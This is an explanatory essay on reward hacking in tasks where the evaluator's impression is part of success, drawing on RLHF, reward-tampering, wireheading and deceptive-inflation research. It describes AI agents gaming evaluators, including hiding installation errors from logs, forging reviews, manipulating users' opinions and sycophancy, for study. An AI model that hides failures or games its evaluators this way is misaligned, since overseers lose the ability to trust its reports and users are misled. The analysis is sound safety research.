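# Tasks Whose Success Partly Consists in How the Evaluator Perceives the Result

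## Tasks where the impression is part of the result

Reward hacking happens when an artificial intelligence system earns a high score without doing what the people who designed the score wanted. It usually occurs in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task and a language model that writes long explanations because the model scoring it associates length with quality.

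Analyses of reward hacking commonly distinguish changing the result itself from changing how it looks to the evaluator. This distinction is harder to draw in writing, comedy, design, persuasion and customer service, because the impression the work makes on people is part of what the customer asked for.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a simple hypothetical case in which a robot cleans an office and is rewarded for how few messes its camera detects. The robot can earn the same reward by cleaning up a mess, covering it with something opaque, or disabling its own vision. The paper notes that cleaning means bringing the outside world into some objective state, which the robot can confirm only through imperfect perception.

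The *outcome* is what the agent brings about, here the state of the floor. The *evaluator* is the person or model whose judgement sets the reward. The *appearance* is what the evaluator can observe of the outcome, here the camera image. Putting a cloth over a coffee stain improves the appearance without changing the outcome.

An *impression* is the beliefs and feelings that an appearance produces in a person. A stand-up comedian's outcome includes an impression, because the comedian is hired to amuse the audience and there is no further result to check beyond their amusement. An office manager's satisfaction with the cleaning, by contrast, is only evidence about whether the floor is clean, and it may be bad evidence.

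Comedy is still open to ordinary reward hacking. Jon the Robot, a mechanical comedian, has played Oregon State University's 32-show tour of clubs in Oregon and greater Los Angeles. If a joke works, Jon asks the crowd to tell the booking agents how funny it was, and if it doesn't, Jon pretends to be stuck in a loop. In a student project at the university, the robot rates each joke as a success, a failure or something in between, based on the amount and duration of the laughter it detects. If a robot comedian earned reward from that rating and learned to play recorded laughter into its own microphone, it would gain reward without amusing the audience. An audience can also be amused without the robot detecting it. Naomi Fitter, a researcher who works with Jon, recalls in IEEE Spectrum that even when a robot's strategy of judging its own jokes was failing, its follow-up lines seemed genuinely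 sarcastic and the audience loved them.

It is unclear whether the amusement of the people in the room could itself be an imitation of something else, though the gap between what the microphone records and what happens in the room is easy to explain.

### How a judgement becomes a reward

A programmer can write a rule that counts messes, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises a good poem. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by printing two language models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asking the reader which is better. The choice does not have a right answer in the way that the question of who is president of the United States does.

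For tasks like the poem, developers let people's judgements stand in for the missing rule. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and in outline it runs as follows:

1. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests.
2. People compare alternative outputs for the same request and mark which they prefer.
3. Developers use those comparisons to train a *reward model*, which reads any output and returns a single number predicting how well people would like it.
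4. The language model produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

Once the comparisons are collected, the reward model can evaluate individual outputs without a person looking at them, using only what it learned from the comparisons. Lambert notes that a preferred answer in that data need not be correct. It only has to be judged better than the alternatives shown. In many newer pipelines, a language model makes the comparisons too.

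A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from person to person. Noise is a defect, but subjectivity and differences between people may not be. If two raters disagree about a date, at least one of them is wrong, but if they disagree about a goldfish poem, possibly neither is. The reward model reduces both kinds of disagreement to one number per output, which doesn't show whether the raters enjoyed a sentence or believed it.

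Using a human judge does not prevent gaming on a plainly factual task either. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp an object from human feedback. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluator. It is easy to say what went wrong, because the evaluator's impression was false and creating an impression was not part of the task.

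### Reading a causal influence diagram

Researchers use graphs called *causal influence diagrams* to work out which parts of the world an agent might gain by influencing. Each diagram has a square node for each decision the agent makes, a diamond for the quantity it maximises, and round nodes for the other relevant variables. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses.

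The task can be drawn as a graph with four nodes in a row. The agent's action leads to the work it produces, the work leads to what the evaluator observes, and the observation leads to the rating, which is the agent's reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its reward, meaning that the arrows lead forward from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

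Two extra nodes illustrate both halves of the rule. The first is the weather, which affects the evaluator's mood and so the rating. No arrow leads from the action to the weather, so the agent has no incentive to influence it. The second is the condition of the work ten years later, which depends on the work but has no arrow to the rating. The agent can affect that condition but gains nothing by doing so. The row of four nodes and these two additions are illustrations that don't come from either of the papers on these diagrams cited here.

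An action can also affect the evaluator's observation directly, without changing the work, as when someone puts a cloth over a stain or a hand in front of a camera. The agent can then get a high rating either by improving the work or by changing only what the evaluator sees. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of this called reward-input tampering, where the agent breaks the intended link between the features a task is about and the information that determines the reward.

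An arrow in these graphs means that one thing can depend on another, but the actual dependence might be nil. As the reward-tampering paper stresses, a diagram can therefore establish that an incentive is absent, but never that one is present.

They have a second limit, which bears directly on the comedian. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The system may therefore earn more reward by shifting those opinions, for instance by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. The paper proposes rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, but the system still has a reason to serve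 posts the user wants.

In the comedian's graph, the audience's amusement is in the same position as the user's opinions were, between the performance and the reward. The rule flags both, but it can't distinguish the influence the designers dread from the one they want, so somebody has to supply that judgement from outside the graph.

### Four kinds of task

How much of the outcome is an impression varies a great deal from task to task.

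Building a bridge counts here as a *purely factual* task because success depends on whether it carries its load, and an inspector's admiration doesn't make the bridge stronger.

Most professional work is *mixed*. It has a *factual part*, which concerns how things are, and an *experience part*, which concerns what it is like for someone to perceive them. A consultant's report should contain the right figures and leave the client feeling clear about what to do. A software interface has to save the file and be pleasant to use. A patient needs the correct diagnosis and also needs to feel heard. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm one offer much the same advice (practise, then rest), but they feel different to read, and for a frightened person that difference is a good part of the help.

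Developers already write reward criteria that mix the two parts. Lambert reproduces a list of ten criteria for an AI judge to use in scoring answers to a museum curator, who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One item requires exactly five artefacts, which anybody can count. Another, tagged "Hard Rule", requires the answer to convey intrigue and mystery. The only item that mentions accuracy combines it with clear organisation and is tagged "Principle". None of the items is about whether the artefacts exist, so a judge following the list could give high marks to five intriguing artefacts that were made up.

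A joke is the standard example of a *purely experiential* task, but facts still matter through what the audience believes. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Human, Funnier*, built a comedy agent that jokes about being a machine. The 32 people in their study found it funnier than a standard GPT model, though the sample is small. Jokes of this type depend on the listener knowing that a machine is telling them, much as a comedian's jokes about their own life depend on the audience knowing who they are.

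In another group of tasks, the *aim is to change a mind*. A campaign speech, for example, succeeds if listeners leave with a different opinion or a new intention to vote. Like a joke, it succeeds through its effect on the listener's mind. But an opinion, unlike a laugh, can be mistaken, and the listeners have an interest in avoiding mistakes that the candidate may not share. Krakovna and colleagues describe a traffic system that could satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and they see no clear line between satisfying users' preferences and influencing them. They present this as a hazard, but influencing preferences is what a speechwriter is asked to do.

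### The evaluator and the audience

In the comedian example so far, the people who laugh also set the reward, but often these are different people. The *audience* is whoever the work is for, and it may or may not include the evaluator.

In RLHF, paid labellers compare the answers, and the users who read them later are usually different people. Lambert observes that longer answers can feel more thorough or even more trustworthy to people assessing them quickly, and that training targets the average preference of many labellers, which any given user may not share. Comedy research has the same split between evaluators and audience. Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson (2025), in *The Theater Stage as Laboratory*, object to testing computer-generated humour on crowdworkers, who have little stake in the material and lack its context, and argue for live audiences who paid to have a good time. They suspect,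 though, that audiences at some early robot shows were responding partly to the novelty of the premise.

When the evaluator is not part of the audience, the comedian's case is much closer to the cleaning robot's. A labeller's laugh is then evidence about whether other people will laugh, just as a camera image is evidence about whether a floor is clean. An agent that learns to please labellers in ways that don't amuse audiences has hacked its reward in the ordinary sense. The difficult cases are those where the judge is also a member of the audience, such as a patient filling in a satisfaction survey or a chatbot user pressing the thumbs-up button.

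Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who wrote a request should also rate the replies. Using a different rater might reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because an outsider is harder to flatter. But an outsider can't report what it was like to be the person who asked, and the developer needs that information when the user's experience is part of the task.

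### The question and four answers to it

Even the cleaning robot's success depends partly on the user's impression. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the robot's full objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. They contrast this with signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether the user seems happy on first seeing the office. Both are impressions, but the one formed after detailed inspection is clearly the better guide.

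When a task is partly meant to make an impression on someone, does it still make sense to distinguish improving the result from improving how it looks to the evaluator? There are four main answers.

- The distinction disappears, because an agent whose task was to produce an impression has succeeded once the impression exists, and nothing is left over for it to fake.
- The distinction survives for the factual part of a mixed goal, and only there can an agent commit *deceptive inflation*, which means scoring better with the evaluator while making the evaluator overrate the work by more on average.
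- The distinction becomes a gap between two impressions, the one a person actually has and the *informed impression* they would have with relevant knowledge, attention and time to reflect.
- The distinction gives way to a different one, between fair and unfair means of producing an impression, so that a laugh won by a good joke and a laugh won by a trick differ even if they feel the same.

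## The view that a good impression is simply success

The case for dropping the distinction begins with a thought experiment in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019). An AI's reward depends entirely on whether a certain person presses a button to approve of its behaviour, and the AI tricks the person into pressing it. If the person is a tester whom the developers invited because they wanted to learn how the AI behaves, the AI has failed the developers. But if the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers only want the inspector to press the button and go away, the AI has done what they wanted, using the same software and the same trick.

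Armstrong calls this failure *wireheading*. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current to the reward centre of its own brain. Armstrong concludes that wireheading is not a natural category and that the word applies only relative to a goal. An AI that pursues the inspector's button press by any route is merely being efficient, because the press was the goal itself rather than a stand-in for good behaviour, as it was with the tester.

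The AI still deceives the inspector, who may have had good reason to interfere. Armstrong addresses whether the AI failed the people who set its goal, but not whether they should have set it.

Someone who holds the view applies the same reasoning to the comedian, whose goal is to amuse the audience. Unlike the cleaning robot, which hides the floor with a cloth, a comedian who amuses the audience has no separate result to hide.

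Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the idea a mathematical form. They treat hackability as a relation between two reward functions, the true one and the proxy that the agent is trained on. Write J₁ for the average total reward that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns under the true function, and J₂ for what it earns under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

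J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the two reward functions rank every policy in the same order, no such switch exists, so the agent can't hack the proxy.

This supports the view, but the guarantee that nothing can go wrong holds only where the reward and the impression rank everything alike. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Suppose a comedian's reward is the volume of laughter. One loud set and one quieter, funnier set are enough to make that reward hackable with respect to amusement. Hackable here means only that some switch between policies would raise the reward while lowering amusement. Skalse and colleagues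 call this definition conservative, since training might never find the switch.

Armstrong's second attempt, *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), says that an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards its goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was supposed to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer does. An AI rewarded for raising air pressure wireheads if it sets all the world's barometers to a high reading, or if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide is a terrible idea, but Armstrong doesn't count it as wireheading, because the pressure really does rise and the AI has acted on the same scale as its goal. Some cases are borderline, because the domes could grow until they merged into one. There is no wireheading if the true goal is the measurement itself, as when an AI competes for a game score and its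 owners don't care how it gets it.

On a factual task, a person's opinion is a measure of the result and is separate from it. An AI can change an inspector's opinion of a bridge, for example, without changing the bridge. At a comedy night, the audience's amusement is closer to being the result itself.

Recent training experiments suggest that the stated goal can affect what a model learns, as well as how people classify its behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models that learned to reward hack also became more misaligned in other ways. When the training prompts presented the hacking as aligned behaviour, the models' misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. The researchers then tried to instil the same belief by training a model on synthetic documents. The model professed the belief, even under adversarial questioning, but this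 gave no such protection, so evidently it matters how the framing is conveyed to the model. These results concern what else a model learns, so they can't settle whether a given trick was a success.

### A goal made only of beliefs

An agent whose goal is to make an impression can do so without trickery, although the inspector example may suggest otherwise. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) analyses a goal that consists entirely of what happens to an audience's beliefs, and the storyteller in it reaches that goal without deceiving anybody.

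In their model an author reveals information over several periods about something the audience doesn't know, such as who committed a murder. The readers start with a probability for each suspect and update it rationally as clues arrive. They have no practical use for the answer. Their enjoyment depends on the path their beliefs take, in one of two ways:

- *Suspense* is high in a period when the next period's beliefs have a high variance, which means that the readers expect to learn something important soon.
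- *Surprise* is high when the readers' belief has just moved a long way.

The author can decide how far readers' beliefs will move but can't push them in a chosen direction on average. Ely and colleagues imagine a reader who thinks there is a 27% chance that the butler did it, and who raises this to 51% when the butler turns up with a bloody glove. Suppose, adding to their example, that a rational reader gave the glove a one-in-three chance of turning up. If it doesn't, the reader's belief has to fall to 15%, because a third of 51 plus two thirds of 15 is 27. A reader who expected to be more suspicious of the butler tomorrow, on average, would already have grounds to be more suspicious today. For the same reason, if readers are 90% sure of the butler's guilt before the last chapter, the last chapter has to confirm it in 90% of such books.

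As a small example of what the author can still do, suppose two chapters are left and the butler is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Let the suspense in each chapter be the standard deviation of the belief the reader will hold at the end of it.

If the next chapter reveals everything, the reader's belief goes from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. Each is a distance of 0.5, so the variance is 0.25 and the suspense is 0.5. The last chapter then has nothing left to reveal and adds no suspense.

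Now suppose the next chapter contains a strong clue that moves the belief to about 0.15 or 0.85, with equal probability. Either move is about 0.354, so that is the suspense. The last chapter then reveals the truth. If the belief is 0.85, the last chapter confirms the butler's guilt with probability 0.85 and overturns it with probability 0.15. The variance is about 0.125, so the suspense is again 0.354. The total suspense is about 0.71.

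The second plan wins because the total variance is fixed. However the author reveals the truth, the variances add up to 0.25 on average, and the square roots of two variances of 0.125 add up to more than the square root of 0.25. The best plan for surprise is slightly different, with a first clue that moves the belief to 0.25 or 0.75.

| What the two chapters do | Total suspense | Average total surprise |
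|---|---|---|
| Reveal everything at once | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Move belief to 0.15 or 0.85, then reveal | 0.707 | 0.604 |
| Move belief to 0.25 or 0.75, then reveal | 0.683 | 0.625 |

The table is an illustration calculated from the formulas of Ely and colleagues. Their measure of suspense adds the variance for both outcomes, which would multiply every figure in the suspense column by √2 without changing the ranking.

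The plan with the most suspense always ends by revealing the truth, because withholding the answer leaves some of the possible variance in readers' beliefs unused. So even an author who cares only about exciting readers leaves them with a true belief.

Deceiving the readers would also defeat the purpose, at least in the long run. An author who has pointed firmly at the butler may want to surprise readers by revealing on the last page that it was the maid. But if readers come to expect this of every book, they will ignore the early clues, and their beliefs won't change until the final paragraph. Ely and colleagues make the same point about a television channel that reruns old matches. If it shows only matches with comebacks, no comeback will surprise anyone, so it has to show some dull matches too.

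All of this depends on the audience being rational and knowing how the author gives out clues. Real readers may trust an author more than they should, and then a false clue can add excitement, at least once. The model therefore proves that a goal defined only by the audience's beliefs can be met honestly, but not that an agent rewarded for exciting real people would choose to meet it that way.

The definitions capture something that people feel. Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2021), in *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense*, tested the definition of suspense with a card game based on blackjack and found that what people expected to learn later influenced how much suspense they felt. Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs That Entertain*, estimated each team's chance of winning, minute by minute, in 2.8 million matches of the video game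 League of Legends. Players were more likely to start another match after a more suspenseful one, especially if they had lost, and less likely after a more surprising one. The researchers then used a computer to search for a better way of letting the outcome emerge over a match. A version found with a model based on economic and psychological theories was predicted to increase play by 43% of the difference in play between winners and losers, and one found with a more flexible statistical model by about 103%.

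The measure was whether a player began another match within an hour. That is some evidence of enjoyment, but a player may also come back because losing was infuriating.

### Faking the measurement of an impression

A reward for an audience's experience has to be based on something a computer can record, such as stars, clicks or laughter, as with the robot comedian's microphone. This weakens the claim that there is nothing left to fake, because these signals can occur without the experience.

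Tom Everitt, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested that wireheading in Armstrong's sense amounts to tampering with the measurement of a goal. In their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues define reward-input tampering more precisely. They allow slight variation in the relationship between the task-relevant features of the world and what the reward function observes. For instance, if the agent and the reward function share a camera, the view changes whenever the agent turns its head. An agent tampers with the input when it changes the relationship beyond the range the designer intended.

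The words "task-relevant" matter because whether an act counts as tampering depends on the task. An agent that holds a picture of a diamond in front of its camera has altered the relationship between the image and the number of diamonds collected, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. This is tampering because the task was to collect diamonds. If the task had been to produce attractive images of diamonds, the picture would have been fine.

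The causal influence diagram can now be redrawn with the audience's experience as a node of its own. In this adaptation, which isn't in the paper, a comedian's action can reach its reward by two routes:

- action → performance → audience's experience → rating → reward
- action → the way experience turns into a rating → rating → reward

If the task-relevant feature is the audience's experience, the agent is supposed to influence it. Telling better jokes changes what people feel, which raises the rating, and this is the intended way to raise it. In such cases the view is right, because success doesn't depend on any fact beyond what the audience feels.

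Raising the rating without improving the experience is tampering, even when the task is purely to give people a good experience. An agent that posts five-star reviews under invented names raises its rating without anyone having had a good experience. A customer-service agent that badgers callers until they give it five stars has changed what five stars mean, and has probably made the calls less pleasant too. There is a grey area, because some ways of asking for ratings are within the intended range. Inviting every caller to leave a rating is ordinary practice, but inviting only the cheerful ones is more questionable.

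So even when an agent can't fake an impression, it can fake the evidence of one. The gap between the evidence and the actual impression is wider when the evaluator isn't in the audience, and wider still for models trained on an AI judge's preferences.

The redrawn diagram also shows that a remedy for unwanted influence can be wrong for a task that requires influence. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of users' original opinions, which removes its incentive to change those opinions. A speechwriting system rewarded this way would have no incentive to persuade anyone, because changes in listeners' opinions would not affect its reward.

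Two examples in the reward-tampering paper show how much depends on the intended task. Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality as a real case of reward-input tampering by humans, who build headsets partly to fool their own brains into registering more interesting circumstances than they are really in. That is tampering if the aim is to be somewhere interesting. A person who puts on a headset to enjoy a game wanted the experience, and the headset has supplied it. (The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine puts the same choice for a whole life.)

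Their other example is a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes. They call this tampering if the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content. If the task were instead to stir people's emotions, as a horror film's is, the influence would be part of the task. Even then, the likes might not be a good record of those emotions.

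A developer might try to block the lower route by computing the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world, a proposal that Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard. A comedian built this way gains nothing from forged reviews, because it knows that it forged them. The method works only if the reward can be computed from an accurate reading of the agent's beliefs and if some observations reveal how the task is going. This is feasible with diamonds, since the agent can look at them before it tampers with its camera. But amusement is observable only through outward signs such as laughs and words, so the agent's beliefs about it are only as good as its understanding of people.

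### Stimulating the brain directly

The oldest objection to the view is that a machine told to make people happy could just stimulate their brains. Here Hibbard defends the view. His 2001 article proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then have that happiness as their basic reward. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the article in his post *Magical Categories*.

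Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that a drug would satisfy this goal, and so would vast numbers of microscopic smiling mannequins. The mannequins aren't happy, so they only produce a false measurement, like the forged reviews. The drug is harder to dismiss because the people who take it really do feel something, just as Armstrong's carbon dioxide really does raise the pressure.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a very powerful machine with the goal of maximising human pleasure. According to the neuroscience they cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to a sensation. The machine could therefore restructure people's brains to put the maximum gloss on one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground. Most people recoil from this, and Muehlhauser and Helm infer that pleasure isn't the only thing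 we value.

People who hold this view can accept that inference. They would say that the machine succeeded at the goal it was given, and that the horrible result shows somebody described the goal badly. For example, if a comedy club asks only for an amused audience, laughing gas in the ventilation would meet the request, even though the club meant an audience amused by the jokes.

Hibbard gave this sort of answer in a 2003 mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that an intelligent machine would form a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice delights him, but he has never thought of giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. When Robin Lee Powell revived the objection in 2006, Hibbard answered that by happiness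 he meant long-term life satisfaction. Powell replied that a machine could latch on to the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard responded that most people would not recognise long-term life satisfaction in a person whose pleasure centres were permanently switched on.

Describing a goal better doesn't by itself make an AI pursue it. In a 2014 passage reproduced by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that an AI might understand that its programmers meant something else but would still pursue the goal they wrote. That is a serious safety worry, but it doesn't count against the view, which is about what success at a given goal consists in.

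Hibbard's own correction weakens this view more. The people he would recognise as satisfied are physically and socially active, have love in their lives and do meaningful work. A person can be wrong about some of those things, such as whether a spouse loves them. Once the goal includes such things, success requires more than a good impression, and an agent can again make a life seem better than it is.

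## The view that only the factual part of a mixed goal can be inflated

On this view, an agent with a mixed goal can fake success at the factual part but not at the experience part. A client can easily be wrong about whether a consultant's figures are correct, but hardly about whether the report was pleasant to read. If the figures turn out to be invented, the client has to withdraw the praise for accuracy but did still enjoy reading the report.

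In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Their main examples are software installations, so applying their definitions to a goal that is partly about experience takes a few extra lines of algebra.

### From what the evaluator sees to what training rewards

The model has these ingredients:

- A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and a course of events is a sequence of states, s.
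- The return G(s) is the total value of that sequence to the person whose goal it is, added up state by state.
- The evaluator sees only the observations O(s). Different sequences can produce the same observations.
- The evaluator's belief B gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind those observations.

Evaluators who can't see the true return have to rate their best guess at it. This is the inferred return:

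G_obs(s) = the sum, over all sequences s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

Suppose an agent's log stops updating. The evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that all went well, for a return of 10, and a 30% chance of a failure, for a return of 0. The inferred return is 7, whichever outcome occurred.

Lang and colleagues assume that an evaluator comparing two courses of events picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the inferred return of the first minus that of the second, and β is a positive number that sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better-looking one. The formula can be inverted to calculate differences in inferred return from how often the evaluator picks each option. A learning system built on the assumption that the evaluator saw everything will wrongly treat these as differences in true return.

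With enough comparisons, the system therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Training then optimizes the policy for average inferred return, J_obs, although the developers wanted the highest average true return, J. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) likewise describes ordinary RLHF as a method that ignores this gap and "hopes for the best".

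The calculation requires observations to be deterministic, meaning that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If observations vary at random, each frequency mixes several probabilities and the formula is harder to invert. The calculation also assumes that people choose by this formula, which real people don't. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

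### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For any sequence, the overestimation error is the amount by which the inferred return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the averages of these errors when the agent follows policy π. Lang and colleagues then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

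- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher Ē⁺ than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference policy and also a lower J.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require any loss of true return.

Overjustification is less familiar, because informing people is usually good. Lang and colleagues imagine a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but instead goes through the old work in detail for the whole hour. The advisor ends up better informed about the student's efforts, but the meeting is largely wasted.

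Their main theorem on these failures takes the reference policy to be the true optimum, π\*, which has the highest possible J. It says that if observations are deterministic and RLHF prefers some truly worse policy π to π\*, then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. On any sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so on average

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

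Subtracting the same equation for π\* and rearranging gives

[Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π\*)] + [Ē⁻(π\*) − Ē⁻(π)] = [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π\*)] + [J(π\*) − J(π)].

Both brackets on the right are positive because π looks better but is worse, so at least one bracket on the left must also be positive. If the first bracket is positive, π shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, π shows overjustification.

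*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality: a worse policy can look optimal only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as the true return it gives up.

An agent can also inflate its results by hiding bad luck. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an episode sometimes starts in a bad state through no fault of the agent. The agent can then collect some extra reward in a way that reveals the bad start, or skip the reward and leave the evaluator unsure how the episode started. If the start was bad enough, RLHF teaches the agent to skip the reward.

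### Two software installations

In the first of their two main examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The user sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed.

Installing the drivers is worth 1 to the user, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, because the user may dislike not being told. When the log shows only that the drivers were installed, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried CUDA, failed, and hid the failure.

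Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, that r is 1, and that a user who sees the silent log thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. The formulas of Lang and colleagues then give these averages:

| What the agent does | True return | Inferred return | Overestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
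| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Logging errors is best for the user, but hiding them earns the best ratings, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them, which is deceptive inflation. This happens whenever the user's estimate of the probability that a silent log conceals a failure is below 5/(5 + r), or about 83% with these numbers. If r were 0, hiding errors would not make the user worse off, but it would still count as deceptive inflation.

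Too much suspicion from the user can make the agent perform worse. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a user who is 90% sure that silence in the log conceals a failure will rate the agent poorly for stopping. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation, which will probably fail, and log the error to show that it isn't hiding anything. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5.

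The other example matters more for mixed goals. The agent installs the programming language Python and then, if it chooses, NumPy, a mathematics library. Here the ordinary log reports failures and is silent about success. The agent can ask for a long log that reports success too, but the user would rather not read it, and Lang and colleagues subtract a penalty for this from the true return. With a penalty of 1 and an even chance of success, their formulas give:

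| What the agent does | True return | Inferred by a suspicious user | Inferred by a trusting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Tries NumPy with the ordinary log | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Tries NumPy with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When the log is silent, the suspicious user thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed, while the trusting user thinks there is a 90% chance. An agent trained on the suspicious user's ratings learns to produce long logs that nobody wants, and one trained on the trusting user's ratings learns not to bother installing NumPy.

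The long log carries a penalty only because the user has to look at it, since the same software ends up on the machine either way. So the true return in this example already mixes fact and experience. Both users judge the unpleasantness of the long log correctly, since they infer the true return of 2.5. All the errors in the table are about whether NumPy is installed.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning system a correct model of the user's belief. In three of four test cases it found the best policy where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, the CUDA example with the even odds. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the system can learn only the average value of the two from ratings, not how the user values each.

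### Splitting a mixed goal

The same pattern holds for any goal that divides cleanly into facts and experience. The derivation is short but isn't in the paper. Write the return as

G(s) = (1 − w) × F(s) + w × X(O(s)),

where F is the value of the factual part, X is the value of the experience, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the experience matters. F depends on what really happened, while X depends only on what the person observed.

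Now assume that the evaluator's belief is consistent with what they saw, so that it gives no probability to any sequence that would have looked different. Lang and colleagues assume this in their installation examples, though their theorem doesn't need it. Every sequence that the evaluator considers possible then contains the same observations, and so has the same X. Averaging over those sequences changes nothing in the experience part, and it drops out of the error:

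G_obs(s) − G(s) = (1 − w) × (believed F − actual F).

Suppose a consultant can either write a report with correct figures, worth 8 for accuracy and 8 for the pleasure of reading it, or invent the figures and spend the time saved on the layout. The invented report is worth 9 for pleasure but only 2 for accuracy, though the client believes its accuracy is worth 8. If w is one half, the honest report has a true return and an inferred return of 8, while the invented one has a true return of 5.5 and an inferred return of 8.5. The client overrates the invented report by 3, which is half of the 6 points by which the client overestimates its accuracy. The extra point of pleasure is a real gain, and it is also why the client rates the invented report above the honest one.

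If w is 1, the inferred return always equals the true return, so every policy has zero error. Deceptive inflation is then impossible by definition, because it requires one policy to have a higher overestimation error than another. Overjustification is impossible for the same reason. The view that a good impression is success is therefore correct for goals made only of experience. At the other extreme, where w is 0, the task is like cleaning an office.

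The algebra has conditions that real tasks can break:

- The evaluator has to be the person whose experience counts. If a labeller rates jokes for other people, those people's amusement belongs in F.
- The evaluator has to remember what they observed. Someone who skimmed a report may believe that it contained a clear summary when it didn't.
- X has to depend on the whole sequence of observations, because a punchline is funny only after its set-up. In Lang and colleagues' model, where value attaches to single states, each state would have to record what the audience has already heard.

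F can include later consequences, such as a business decision the client makes because of the figures. *RLHS* (2025) objects that Lang and colleagues limit the user's utility to the time of the interaction and leave out such consequences.

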